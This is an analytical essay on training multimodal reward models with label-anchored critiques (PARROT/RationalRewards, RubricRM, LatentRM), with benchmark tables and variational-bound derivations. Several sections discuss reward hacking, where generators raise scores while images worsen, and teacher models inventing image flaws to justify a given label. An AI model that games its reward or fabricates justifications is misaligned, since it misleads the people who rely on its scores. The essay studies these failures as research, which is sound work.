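| Text faithfulness | 4.0 | 4.0 | Tie |
| Image faithfulness | 2.8 | 3.9 | B |
| Physical and visual quality | 3.7 | 1.6 | A |
| Text rendering | N/A | N/A | N/A |

The summary would be that an extra leg is worse than a missing fence. This critique is sensible, and anyone who read it could predict the label. But the annotator may have chosen A because its cat was prettier, a reason that doesn't fit well under any of the four headings.

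Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, drop the fixed headings. They argue that a realistic image needs physical plausibility while a creative one needs novelty, so their teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes a new rubric for each pair. The rubric lists a few aspects (between three and four on average), gives each a weight, and describes what each score means. An image's total is the weighted sum of its scores, and the image with the higher total wins:

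S(image) = Σ_i w_i · s_i

Kan and colleagues also give their teacher the human label. They argue, much as Wang and colleagues do, that the quality of the training text shouldn't depend on whether the teacher can pick the winner without it.

If the weights are free, however, a teacher that is given the label can choose weights that produce it without changing the scores of either picture. The student has to choose the weights without the label. In the cat example, using only image faithfulness and physical quality, edit B wins by 3.21 to 3.07 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. With the weights swapped, edit A wins by 3.43 to 2.29.

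### The consistency filter

The hint doesn't ensure that the critique supports the label. Wang and colleagues therefore query the teacher again, this time with the critique but without the hint, and keep the critique only if the teacher's answer matches the recorded preference. In their formula, C = 1 means keep:

C(x, y, z) = 1 if argmax_y′ P_teacher(y′ | x, z) = y, and 0 otherwise

The argmax picks the verdict y′ to which the teacher assigns the highest probability. The formula includes the whole comparison x, but the printed prompt leaves out the images. It contains the user's instruction, the full critique, and a question about which image is preferred overall, with three allowed answers: A, B or a tie.

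The teacher's second answer therefore depends only on the critique's text, which includes every score, every named winner and the summary. In the cat example the summary favors A, so the critique passes. It would also pass if the teacher had justified the label by inventing a smear across edit B's background. If the teacher had invented a flaw in A, the critique would fail only if the flaw were serious enough to reverse the verdict. A text-only check can thus catch only hallucinations that count against the recorded winner, although Wang and colleagues say that the filter rejects hallucinations. A critique that merely repeated the hint would also pass, and the prompt for pairs doesn't forbid repeating it.

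Kan and colleagues use simple arithmetic for the equivalent check. They discard any output with missing aspects, scores out of range or weights that don't add up to 100%. Then they compute each image's weighted total and remove the sample if the non-preferred image has the higher one. This check also doesn't use the images themselves.

About 72% of PARROT's critiques survive the filter, which leaves roughly 57,600 pairs: 21,600 for editing and 36,000 for text-to-image. (Both counts are exactly 72% of the originals, so they look like estimates from the overall rate.) Wang and colleagues found three common faults among the rejects, without saying how frequent each was:

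- Visual hallucination: the critique describes something that isn't in the picture, such as a sunset, and this leads to the wrong verdict.
- Ignoring the label: the teacher favors the losing image despite the hint, especially when the two images are close in quality.
- Vagueness: the critique offers generic remarks, for instance that both images are of reasonable quality, from which nobody could pick a winner.

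The 72% is hard to interpret without knowing how many critiques would have passed the filter with no hint. Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that anchoring produces largely coherent rationales, but the teacher agrees with human choices on 64–76% of benchmark pairs when it judges unaided. If it did equally well on the training pairs, and its critiques matched its verdicts, about as many unanchored critiques would have passed. The training pairs may be harder or noisier than the benchmarks, in which case the hint did help. Running the filter on unanchored critiques of the same pairs would settle this, but Wang and colleagues don't report doing so.

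The filter also changes which comparisons the student learns from. If the teacher's output goes against the hint mostly when two images are closely matched, the filter removes a disproportionate number of those pairs. It probably also removes some pairs that the annotators got wrong. The remaining data are cleaner and easier, which could raise the student's accuracy even if the critiques were of little use.

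### From pairs to single images

The student then learns by ordinary fine-tuning to write the surviving critiques and verdicts from x alone, without the hint. This teaches it to compare two images, but in reinforcement learning the model has to score images one at a time. Wang and colleagues report that a model trained only on pairs often fails at this because it relies on a second image for contrast.

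They fix this with "pointwise projection". The teacher receives one image, the filtered critique of its pair, and a note of whether the image was A or B. It then scores the image from 1 to 4 on each applicable aspect and justifies the scores. The critique serves as a hint, but they prompt the teacher not to mention it and to write as if the judgement were its own. The student's training text therefore looks like an independent assessment of one image, although the teacher wrote it with knowledge of the other image and, indirectly, of the human label.

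For edit A in the example, the teacher would receive the comment about the missing fence and probably mark the image down for it. Without the comment, it might never have detected that the fence was gone.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this step goes beyond the bound, which they derived for pairs, and they identify two risks. The teacher might rank the images correctly but score both highly, even if one is clearly inferior. Its score for an image might also depend on the image it was originally paired with, so that a mediocre picture scores well after a comparison with a terrible one. The detailed scales and the instruction to judge independently are meant to reduce both risks. The description of the method includes no second filter to check that the preferred image gets the higher score.

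The final training set combines pairs and single images. The editing data includes about 43,200 single-image samples, two for each surviving pair. The text-to-image data includes about 55,000, although two per pair would give 72,000. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### Accuracy on five test sets

The table shows how often each model's choice matches the human choice, in per cent. These are the main results, except for the plain distillation row, which comes from the ablation.

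| Model | MMRB2, text-to-image | MMRB2, editing | EditReward-Bench | GenAI-Bench, text-to-image | GenAI-Bench, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 133 | 1,700 | 900 |
| Untrained 8B model | 59.4 | 61.7 | 51.9 | 55.1 | 50.1 |
| RationalRewards (8B) | 64.2 | 70.3 | 66.2 | 69.8 | 80.1 |
| Teacher (32B) | 64.1 | 67.3 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 76.3 |
| Plain distillation (8B) | 57.4 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
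| EditReward (7B, scalar) | – | 67.2 | 57.0 | – | 65.7 |
| UnifiedReward (7B, scalar) | 59.8 | – | – | 67.9 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 71.3 | 66.2 | 78.9 |

The MMRB2 columns are the most trustworthy because their scores for the untrained model, the teacher and Gemini 2.5 Pro match those Hu and colleagues published. The benchmark is also deliberately hard. Hu and colleagues ran nine models as judges on each candidate pair, in both orders, and discarded the pair if at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Human annotators agree with one another on about 95% of the remaining pairs. Training improves the 8B model's score by 4.8 points for text-to-image and 8.6 for editing. With 1,000 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the editing gain is well beyond sampling noise and the text-to-image gain probably is too.

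RationalRewards matches its teacher on text-to-image and beats it by 3 points on editing, with a quarter of the parameters. Wang and colleagues call RationalRewards competitive with Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is fair for editing, where it is one point behind Gemini on MMRB2 and slightly ahead on GenAI-Bench, but overstates its text-to-image performance on MMRB2, where it trails by 6.3 points.

The other three columns need more caution. EditReward-Bench has only 133 pairs, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points, and the student's two-point lead over its teacher could easily be chance. Kan and colleagues also tested the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B on this benchmark's two-way comparisons and measured 68.4%, above the trained model's 66.2% in the table. They must have run the test differently, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored higher in their version (80.5%). But the untrained model's score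 rose by 16 points and Gemini's by only 9, so the gain from training may depend heavily on how the test is run.

Similarly, for text-to-image on GenAI-Bench, Kan and colleagues report 63.3% for the untrained model, not 55.1%. With that baseline, the improvement would be 6.5 points instead of 14.7.

For editing, the column seems to mix two scoring rules. Random guessing scores 25.9% in Wu and colleagues' results, so their version must allow answers besides A and B, presumably ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 57.0% in their version and 73.0% in Wang and colleagues' table, but the table's 65.7% for EditReward comes from Wu and colleagues' paper. RationalRewards' apparent 14-point lead over EditReward could therefore come largely from the change of rules. (The EditReward row also combines two models, with 57.0 from a version built on Qwen2.5-VL and 65.7 from one built on MiMo-VL.) It isn't clear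 which rule produced the untrained model's 50.1%. That score would be chance with two possible answers but well above chance with four, so the 30-point gain from training is uncertain as well.

Wang and colleagues also say that RationalRewards needs 10 to 20 times less training data than comparable scalar models. The claim fits UnifiedReward, which used more than a million pairs, while RationalRewards started from 80,000. But EditReward used 200,000, only 2.5 times as many in total, or about 7 times as many if only the editing pairs are counted. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the reduction comes from the teacher's existing knowledge, which reaches the student through the critiques.

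By August 2026, Kan and colleagues had trained two 9-billion-parameter models that outperformed RationalRewards, previously the best open model. One reached 72.0% on MMRB2 text-to-image and the other reached 75.4% on editing. Both had a newer base model and a much stronger teacher, so their higher scores are weak evidence that flexible rubrics are better than fixed headings.

### What the ablation leaves open

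Wang and colleagues tested whether much of this improvement came simply from copying a larger model. They trained the same 8B model on the same amount of text from the same teacher, but without PARROT. This plain distillation scored lower than RationalRewards on all five test sets, by 4.7 points (MMRB2 editing) to 17.3 points (GenAI-Bench editing). On MMRB2 text-to-image it reached 57.4%, against 64.2% for RationalRewards and 59.4% for the model before any of this training. They attribute the gains to the "structured rationalization process" rather than to access to a larger teacher.

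The experiment shows that copying this teacher isn't enough, but the two students differ in more than how the teacher wrote its critiques. In plain distillation, the teacher apparently never received the human labels, and no filter compared its verdicts with them, so the student learned only the teacher's own judgments. RationalRewards learned from about 57,600 pairs on which the critique's verdict matched the human label. If the teacher was as accurate on the training pairs as on the benchmarks, between a quarter and a third of the verdicts in the plain-distillation data contradicted the human choice.

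So the comparison confounds anchoring with access to the labels, and labels alone can have a large effect. When Wu and colleagues trained a scalar model on their preference data without rationales, its accuracy on GenAI-Bench editing rose from 40.5% to 64.0%. Both scores come from the same version of the test. This 23.5-point gain is larger than any gap in Wang and colleagues' ablation.

The student scores higher than its teacher in every column, even though Wang and colleagues list dependence on the teacher as a limitation and describe the teacher's quality as an upper bound on the student's. This lead also suggests that the labels matter, because a model that only imitated the teacher would have no obvious way to outscore it. The labels contain information about human taste that the teacher lacks, and both the hint and the filter pass it on to the student.

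PARROT uses the label in two places, so a full test would need four students. Wang and colleagues report two of them:

| Teacher receives the label | Filter uses the label | MMRB2, text-to-image |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 64.2 (RationalRewards) |
| No | No | 57.4 (plain distillation) |
| No | Yes | Not reported |
| Yes | No | Not reported |

The third row would be the most informative. In it, the teacher would write its critiques without the hint, and the filter would keep those that agreed with the annotator. The labels would still reach the student through the filter, so any remaining advantage for RationalRewards would come from the hint. The fourth row would show what the filter contributes, which no experiment in the paper isolates.

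Even results from all four students wouldn't show whether the critiques are necessary. Testing that would require training the same 8B model on the same labelled pairs with the verdict alone. The critiques may not improve the score, since in the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments on text, training on the verdict alone scored slightly higher than training on both the verdict and human justifications. The closest available comparison is on MMRB2 editing, where EditReward, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 200,000 labels, scores 67.2% and a 7-billion-parameter version of RationalRewards scores 68.5%. The difference is smaller than the standard error. RationalRewards used only 30,000 editing pairs, which favors the critiques, but it also had help from a 32-billion-parameter teacher.

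Kan and colleagues' results don't resolve the issue either. Their main ablation compares the base model, the model after fine-tuning on the teacher's rubrics, and the model after a further round of reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning raises the 9-billion-parameter editing model from 64.4% to 73.8% on MMRB2, and reinforcement learning adds another 1.6 points. Reinforcement learning rewards the student for matching the teacher's score differences on each aspect, and the teacher produced those scores with access to the human label, so both rounds pass on the human labels together with the reasoning. The results do show that an anchored pipeline can work with a different teacher, different base models and no fixed list of aspects.

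### Training image generators with the critiques

Wang and colleagues also used RationalRewards as the reward in reinforcement learning, with the algorithm DiffusionNFT. For each prompt, the algorithm generates a group of images, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the generator towards the higher-scoring images and away from the lower-scoring ones. The reward is the plain average of the applicable aspect scores. For the two cat pictures, the reward would be (4.0 + 2.8 + 3.7)/3 = 3.50 for A and (4.0 + 3.9 + 1.6)/3 = 3.17 for B.

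The aspect scores are averaged before the reward reaches the generator, so the generator receives one number for A, with no indication that the fence was the problem. A picture that scored 3.5 on every aspect would earn the same reward. The paper's main text describes dense feedback on each aspect, in contrast to "a single opaque scalar", but RationalRewards differs from a scalar model here only in how it arrives at the number.

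The table gives the overall scores of three text-to-image generators on the UniGenBench++ benchmark. MultiReward is a scalar reward, and the 32B judge is PARROT's teacher, used directly without preference training.

| Generator | Before training | MultiReward | 32B judge | RationalRewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 60.97 | 60.12 | 66.53 | 70.34 |
| SD-3.5-Medium | 60.71 | 62.55 | 66.71 | 70.56 |
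| Qwen-Image | 78.36 | 75.61 | 80.17 | 82.60 |

RationalRewards ranks first for all three. The paper's text compares RationalRewards' result on FLUX.1-dev with 62.55 for MultiReward and 66.71 for the 32B judge, but those two scores are for SD-3.5-Medium. With the correct figures, its lead on FLUX.1-dev is slightly larger.

A second, more important discrepancy is in the overall scores. For the untrained generators, the overall score is the average of the benchmark's ten category scores, to within 0.03. For the generators trained with RationalRewards, that average is 67.9, 65.8 and 81.1, below the reported totals. Using these averages, the gains are 7.0, 5.1 and 2.8 points rather than 9.4, 9.9 and 4.2, though RationalRewards still ranks first for every generator. SD-3.5-Medium also got worse at writing text inside images, which can't be seen from the totals. Its score in that category fell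 from 15.2 to 10.1, even though text rendering is one of the four aspects.

The editing results follow a similar pattern, but the gains are smaller. On ImgEdit-Bench, training with RationalRewards raised the editor Flux.1 Kontext from 3.52 to 3.84, compared with 3.66 for EditReward and 3.67 for the 32B judge. Qwen-Image-Edit rose from 4.27 to 4.38 with RationalRewards, but scored 4.25 with each of the other two rewards.

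Wang and colleagues' broadest claim is that reasoning makes a reward resistant to reward hacking, in which a generator raises its score without producing better images. They show that during training with a scalar model, the reward climbs while the images visibly deteriorate, whereas training with RationalRewards brings steady improvement. Their explanation in the model card is that RationalRewards must write coherent critiques "tied to concrete evaluation axes" before it gives a score, which makes an undeserved score harder to produce.

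The scores partly support this. MultiReward lowered Qwen-Image's score by 2.75 points, while both reasoning judges raised it. But scalar rewards didn't always lower scores. On another benchmark, GEdit-Bench, EditReward improved Qwen-Image-Edit from 7.56 to 7.77, and RationalRewards improved it to 8.29. The rewards also differ in their training data and accuracy, so we can't conclude from the tables that written reasoning made the difference. Requiring a written critique constrains the reward model, not the generator. If the reward model can't detect a flaw in an image, it can still praise the image fluently and score it highly.

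Longer training might also lead to reward hacking with RationalRewards. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that combining several rewards delays hacking and makes it less severe, but that shortcuts can still dominate if training goes on long enough. Wang and colleagues say in one place that a run takes about 384 GPU-hours and in another that it takes about 16, so it is hard to tell how long they trained with RationalRewards without hacking.

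The critique's text can also be used, along with its scores, to improve generated images. After an image is generated, RationalRewards generates a critique and a more specific prompt. If any aspect scores below 3.0, the generator runs once more with the new prompt. For edit A, the new prompt might add an instruction to keep the fence. Without further training, this method raised Flux.1 Kontext's score on ImgEdit-Bench to 4.01, compared with 3.84 from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did better on GEdit-Bench (7.37 against 7.23).

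Wang and colleagues admit that part of the benefit could come from any longer prompt. On a benchmark of physically realistic edits, a tool that rewrites the prompt before seeing any image raised the same editor's score from 41.1 to 45.3, which is most of the gain to 48.1 that the critiques produced. They don't report a run in which the untrained 8B model or the 32B teacher writes the critiques, which would show whether PARROT's training improved them.

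## Which approximations separate the pipeline from the bound?

According to Wang and colleagues, PARROT's anchoring stage constructs q, its filter raises the prediction term, and its fine-tuning shrinks the KL term. None of the three stages does exactly what they describe. They acknowledge two of the departures, calling the filter an approximation and saying that scoring single images goes beyond the bound. Comparing their formulas with their prompts and training data reveals the others. Some departures probably matter little, while the text-only check and the handling of doubtful labels look the most serious.

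### An explainer that nobody fits

The bound holds for any q, so a prompted teacher can serve as q. Variational inference also fits q to the student's true posterior, but PARROT does not. The teacher's weights never change, and only the hint in the prompt moves its text towards the posterior. Even a teacher that followed Bayes' rule perfectly would sample from the posterior given by its own prior and likelihood, whereas the bound concerns the student's posterior.

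Wang and colleagues report no value for the ELBO, so the size of the gap is unknown. Both models are open, so the ELBO would be fairly easy to estimate. Each critique requires three log-probabilities: the teacher's for the critique given the hint, the student's for the critique without the hint, and the student's for the label given the critique. The sum of the two student log-probabilities minus the teacher's, averaged over many critiques, estimates the ELBO for the unfiltered teacher.

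Results on text suggest that fitting the explainer can matter a lot. In *GRAM-R2*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to justify a given label, using 40,500 comparisons with human-written feedback. They then had several explainers write rationales for the same 100,000 labelled pairs and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each set. On the benchmark RM-Bench, the reward model scored 64.7% with rationales from GPT-4o and 66.2% with rationales from DeepSeek-R1, both of which were only prompted. It scored 69.3% with rationales from a fitted explainer of 8 billion parameters and 74.8% with one of 32 billion, though both explainers are much smaller than DeepSeek-R1.

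This comparison isn't quite a test of variational fitting, because the trained explainers learned to imitate human feedback rather than to maximise an ELBO, and that feedback gave them information the prompted explainers lacked. Still, the prompted explainers did worse despite being strong general models, and PARROT's teacher is also a prompted model.

### A yes-or-no filter

The prediction term is an average of log-probabilities. A critique that makes the recorded label 99% probable contributes −0.01, and one that makes it 51% probable contributes −0.67, but PARROT's filter passes both. The check also allows "tie" as an answer, so the recorded label can be the most probable of the three answers with a probability just above one third. A critique could therefore pass while contributing about −1.1.

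How far does filtering move q? Suppose that a fraction a of q's critiques for some comparison pass. The filter removes the failures and rescales the rest, so each surviving critique has probability q(z)/a. The divergence from the old distribution is

KL(q_kept ‖ q) = Σ_z q_kept(z) · log( q_kept(z) / q(z) ) = log(1/a) = −ln a

If a is 0.72, this comes to 0.33 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). But 72% is the survival rate for the whole dataset, and individual comparisons could have different pass rates. If every comparison had a 72% pass rate, the filter would move q by 0.33 nats on each of them. If instead 72% of comparisons always passed and the rest never did, the filter would discard data but leave q unchanged on every surviving comparison.

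Moving q isn't the same as improving it. Let R be the log-ratio log P(y, z | x) − log q(z), whose average under q is the ELBO. Before filtering, the ELBO is a · R_pass + (1 − a) · R_fail, where the subscripts mark the averages for critiques that pass and fail. Afterwards it is R_pass + ln a. The filter therefore raises the bound only if

R_pass − R_fail > −ln a / (1 − a)

With a pass rate of 72%, the right-hand side is 1.17. If the hint has raised the probabilities of good and bad critiques by the same factor, the passing critiques must make the label about 3.2 times as probable as the failing ones do (in the geometric mean). A filter that rejects critiques favoring the wrong image may well meet this condition, but not when q is perfect, because R is then the same for every critique. In the three-rationale version of the oxygen example, filtering the true posterior would remove the science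 rationale and lower the ELBO from −0.511 to −0.562, even though the prediction term improves.

Exact rejection sampling draws a rationale from the prior and accepts it with probability P(y|x,z), as *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) explains. In the oxygen example, this would accept the capitals rationale 90% of the time, respiration 60% and science 10%, and the accepted samples would follow the true posterior exactly. In mathematics, the reasoning nearly determines the final answer, so these probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and a hard filter resembles the exact method, although the paper still calls the usual practice too coarse. A hard filter suits preferences less well, because two people can accept the same list of flaws and choose different images.

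PARROT couldn't simply accept critiques in proportion to P(y|x,z), because its teacher has already seen the label when it writes them. That would count the label twice, so the acceptance rule must also correct for how much seeing the label raised each critique's probability. *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* (2026) gives a graded rule for general latent variables and proves that the divergence from the true posterior never increases as rejection becomes stricter, a guarantee that a yes-or-no filter lacks.

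### Which model runs the check, and what it receives

The prediction term contains the student's probability of the label, P(y|x,z), but the filter queries the teacher. A critique that leads the 32-billion-parameter teacher to the right verdict might not do the same for the 8-billion-parameter student. This mismatch is probably small, because the critique states scores and winners that either model can read.

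Writing the critique is harder for the student than reading it. The teacher may detect that a fence has vanished from a corner of the picture when the student's vision is too weak to find the fence. Fine-tuning then teaches the student to mention missing fences even though it can't tell when one is missing. The filter can't detect this problem because it runs before the student writes anything.

The printed prompt omits the images, which is a bigger problem. The filter therefore tests P(y|c,z), where c is the user's instruction, instead of P(y|x,z), and it treats any visual claim in the critique as true.

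An invented flaw in the losing image therefore passes, and telling the teacher which image lost gives it a strong incentive to invent flaws there. Wang and colleagues' model card, which the account JasperHaozhe posted on Hugging Face, nevertheless states without qualification that "hallucinated or non-predictive rationales are removed".

The filter might do little to reduce the share of critiques that rest on an invented flaw. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 of 100 critiques rest on one, 15 of them in the image that lost and 5 in the image that won. The filter rejects those 5, along with 23 others that are vague or ignore the label. Of the 72 that remain, 15 (21%) still rest on an invented flaw, slightly more than the original 20%.

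Adding the images to the prompt might not fix the problem, because a model given the text "Winner: A" can copy the answer without using them. A stricter check would also delete the scores, the named winners and the summary. One could then attach the same critique to a different pair of images. If the verdict stayed the same, the images would not be influencing it.

### What fine-tuning converges to

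Wang and colleagues point out that, with q fixed, minimising the KL term amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's critiques. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) derives the general result that fine-tuning on filtered samples minimises the KL divergence from the filtered distribution to the model. It also warns that the model can overfit to the finite pool of samples the method uses.

Neither derivation spells out what a student converges to when it doesn't receive the label that its teacher had. Let p(y|x) be the frequency with which people give each label to a comparison. On average, the student minimises

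Σ_y p(y|x) · KL( q(z|x,y) ‖ P(z|x) )

Now define the mixture m(z|x) = Σ_y p(y|x) · q(z|x,y). Adding and subtracting log m(z|x) turns the sum into

Σ_y p(y|x) · KL( q(z|x,y) ‖ m(z|x) ) + KL( m(z|x) ‖ P(z|x) )

The student can change only the second part, which is zero when P(z|x) = m(z|x). The optimum is therefore the mixture of the teacher's label-conditioned critiques, weighted by how often each label occurs.

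Take the two cat pictures again, where edit A has lost the fence and edit B's cat has five legs. Suppose that 70% of annotators choose A and 30% choose B, and that the teacher's critiques have these invented probabilities:

| Main point of the critique | Teacher told "A" | Teacher told "B" | Student's optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's cat has five legs (true) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.56 |
| B's background is smeared (false) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.14 |
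| A has lost the fence (true) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| A's cat is blurred (false) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

This optimum is sound as a forecast of what people choose. The student argues for A 70% of the time and for B 30% of the time. Because each critique reveals its label, the KL term can't fall below 0.61 nats, the entropy of a 70/30 split, and the prediction term is zero. The resulting ELBO of −0.61 equals the average log-probability that a perfectly calibrated predictor would achieve.

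A single sampled critique agrees with a randomly chosen annotator 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, compared with 70% for always picking A. Sampling many critiques and taking a majority vote would raise agreement to 70%.

The content of the critiques is more worrying. Every critique argues confidently for one side, and none mentions that people would disagree. Even with no hint in its prompt, the student writes a false critique 17% of the time. If the teacher invents flaws only to justify a label, fine-tuning teaches the student to invent them without a hint.

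Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning*, prove a related result for models whose hidden reasoning is a set of numerical vectors with Gaussian distributions. For a fixed q, the best prior mean is the average of the answer-conditioned means, including any shift that comes purely from knowing the answer. They call this shift answer leakage and its effect prior contamination. Fitting the prior better doesn't help, because it then matches the contaminated q more closely. Li and colleagues add a second penalty that pulls q back towards what the prior can produce. PARROT has no such penalty because it never changes the teacher.

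Real datasets often record a single label for each pair, so a 70/30 split appears only across similar comparisons. With enough training on the same data, the student could memorise the critique for each recorded label instead of learning the split.

### Lost pairs and wrong labels

When a critique fails the filter, PARROT drops the whole comparison. The surviving comparisons follow a new distribution, proportional to p(x,y) · a(x,y), where a(x,y) is the pass rate for that comparison and label. The ELBO doesn't account for dropped data. Maximum likelihood training fits the model to every recorded choice, including those that are hard to explain.

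The new distribution probably favors easy pairs, since the teacher tends to ignore the hint on close ones. Suppose that 60% of pairs are easy and pass 90% of the time, and the other 40% are hard and pass 45% of the time. Then 72% of all pairs pass, and the share of hard pairs falls from 40% before filtering to 25% among those that pass.

Similar methods for mathematical reasoning have the same bias. Zhou and colleagues show that filtering a model's own solutions and fine-tuning on those that pass implicitly weights each question by the model's accuracy on it. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* reaches the same conclusion for methods that draw the same number of samples for every prompt. One remedy is to draw more samples for hard prompts.

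With preferences, the filter can also reduce the minority's share of the labels. Suppose the teacher itself leans towards A in the earlier example, where the labels split 70/30. Critiques for A might pass 80% of the time and critiques for B only 50%, so the surviving labels would split 79/21. The student would then underestimate the popularity of edit B because fewer of the teacher's critiques for it passed the filter.

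Lee and colleagues selected their training data in roughly the opposite way. They trained small networks to predict preferences from surface features of the text, such as those a readability tool computes, and discarded the 40% of samples with the lowest loss. They reasoned that a reward model may learn a spurious cue from pairs whose preferences can be predicted from surface features alone. PARROT may keep many such pairs.

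It is also possible to reject bad rationales without losing comparisons. Wang, Mu and colleagues sample four candidates for each labelled pair and keep the one with the highest score on

score = −log π(z | x, y) / log π(z)

where π is the explainer. A rationale scores well if it is probable given the comparison and its label but improbable on its own, which penalises stock phrases. Suppose that two rationales both have a log-probability of −50 in context. If the first has −200 on its own and the second has −60, they score −0.25 and −0.83, and the first wins. This rule doesn't check whether a rationale is true either, but every pair gets one.

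Mistaken labels cause a different problem. A wrong label makes a Bradley–Terry model slightly less accurate, whereas PARROT prompts the teacher to write several paragraphs defending that label. Lee and colleagues give this as a reason not to condition q on the label at all, because a q that is conditioned on it may produce "spurious justification solely to match any given label".

The true posterior would give the recorded label less weight than the pipeline does. Suppose that annotators pick the image they don't prefer 10% of the time, and that from the pictures alone the model assigns 95% probability to rationales favoring B. The recorded label is A. The weight on rationales favoring B is 0.95 · 0.10 = 0.095, and the weight on rationales favoring A is 0.05 · 0.90 = 0.045. After renormalising, 68% of the posterior still favors B, so the label is probably a mistake. The anchored prompt still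 steers the teacher toward arguing for A, and if the teacher argues for B instead, the filter discards its critique.

The filter removes a mislabelled pair from the training set if the teacher doesn't follow the hint, but if it does, the pair stays in with a fluent false justification. Flipping a few hundred labels and counting how many critiques still pass would show which happens more often.

### One pass

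Unlike expectation-maximisation, PARROT never improves q after fine-tuning the student. Fine-tuning changes the student's prior and likelihood, and therefore its true posterior, but the critiques stay the same. The bound for that fixed set of critiques may rise while the probability of the recorded preferences falls, as in the example where q always produced the science rationale.

Zhou and colleagues refit q in every round. Wang, Mu and colleagues run three rounds of self-training but never change the explainer. In each round, the reward model labels 500,000 new comparisons and the explainer generates rationales for them.

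Lee and colleagues identify another problem with a single pass. As training proceeds, the model's reasoning drifts away from the stored critiques, so the part that predicts the preference is trained on text unlike what it will later receive. They avoid this by sampling fresh rationales from the current model throughout training.

A second round of PARROT would be simple to run. The trained student would receive the hint and write new critiques, and those that passed the filter would be used for another round of fine-tuning. But this might not help. When Wang, Mu and colleagues replaced the explainer's rationales for unlabelled data with the reward model's own, accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 85.7% to 84.1%. A student that explains its own training labels could also reinforce its mistakes.

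### Scores for single images

The bound does not cover the step from pairs to single images. This step has two risks, which Wang and colleagues call calibration drift (the order is right but the absolute scores are wrong) and context dependence (an image's score still reflects the image it was paired with).

Calibration drift is hard to detect because pairwise preferences contain no information about the absolute level of scores. Adding 0.5 to every score, for example, changes no ranking. A constant error does little harm in reinforcement learning, since DiffusionNFT subtracts the average reward of each group of images. But a half-point error would affect the refinement loop, which has a fixed threshold of 3.0, and the choice of reinforcement-learning prompts, which Wang and colleagues select from those whose first images average less than 3.0.

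Context dependence comes from how the training text is made. Suppose the teacher scores an edit with a missing fence at 2.8 when the pair's critique mentions the fence, and at 3.8 when the other edit is also missing the fence and the critique doesn't mention it. The student receives neither the other edit nor the critique. If both situations are equally common, the score that minimises its average squared error is 3.3, which is wrong in both cases.

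A bound that covered this step would have two hidden critiques, one per image, and each prior would depend on a single image. The KL term would then penalise a critique of edit A for including anything that only a comparison with B could have revealed. Wang, Mu and colleagues use a simpler method that keeps the reward model pairwise. To score a response, they have the language model being trained write a reference response to the same prompt, and use the probability that the reward model prefers the scored response to the reference. The score then depends explicitly on the reference, but the reward model is still used for the kind of comparison it was trained on.

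The table lists a check for each approximation. "Authors" marks points that Wang and colleagues make, and "analysis" marks inferences from their formulas, prompts and reported results.

| Approximation | Whose point | Likely effect | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompted teacher replaces a fitted q | Analysis | A gap of unknown size | Estimate the ELBO and log P(y\|x) on held-out pairs |
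| A yes-or-no filter replaces the expected log-probability | Authors call it an approximation; its size is analysis | Weak critiques count as much as strong ones | Record the label's probability for each critique and train with graded weights |
| The teacher's verdict replaces the student's | Analysis | Small for reading critiques, perhaps large for writing them | Repeat the filter with the student and fact-check the critiques it writes |
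| The check omits the images | Analysis, against the authors' claim about hallucinations | False claims that support the label survive | Have people verify visual claims in critiques that passed |
| Fine-tuning on label-conditioned critiques | Authors give the objective; the mixture is analysis | One-sided critiques, with invented flaws that no longer need a hint | Sample many critiques for pairs on which annotators split |
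| The filter drops whole comparisons | Authors report failures on subtle pairs; the shift is analysis | Fewer hard pairs and minority choices | Compare pass rates by annotator agreement |
| The hint treats every label as correct | Analysis | Fluent defences of mistakes | Flip known labels and measure the pass rate |
| One pass, with no return to q | Analysis | Critiques that no longer match the student's posterior | Run a second round and compare held-out log-probability |
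| Scores for single images | Authors | Calibration drift and context dependence | Score the same image after pairing it with different partners |

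## Can explanations be learned without showing the explainer the preference?

PARROT gives its teacher the preference label, which causes several of its problems. In LatentRM, a reward model for text that Lee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, a generator critiques the candidate outputs without access to that label. A scorer then uses the critique to give each output a numerical score. Training favors critiques that help the scorer predict the recorded preference.

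### Setting q to the prior

Lee and colleagues give two reasons for not conditioning q on the label. Fitting such a q would mean training a second language model, which is expensive, and that model might learn to justify any label it received. They therefore set q(z|x,y) = P(z|x), which makes the generator its own q. The KL term is then zero, and only the prediction term remains:

ELBO = E_P(z|x)[ log P(y|x,z) ]

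Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, had already used the same bound for mathematics, with a model's reasoning as z and the reference answer as y. They too wanted to avoid training a large model of the posterior.

LatentRM already trains two networks, because its scorer is a separate copy of the generator. Conditioning on the label would require extra computation for the KL term, but not necessarily a third network. Wen and colleagues get both distributions from a single language model by using two prompt templates, one with the reasoning before the answer and one with the answer first. *RAVR* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also uses one model with two prompts. The worry about invented justifications is a more serious reason to withhold the label than the extra computation.

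### The training loop

Both networks start from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open language model with 4 billion parameters. The generator's prompt asks for a list of criteria in order of priority, an evaluation of every output, and finally a score from 0 to 10 for each. In the scorer, a scalar head with weights w replaces the layer that predicts the next word. The scorer reads the comparison and the critique, and for each output i it takes the state h_i just before the written score:

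s_i = w · h_i

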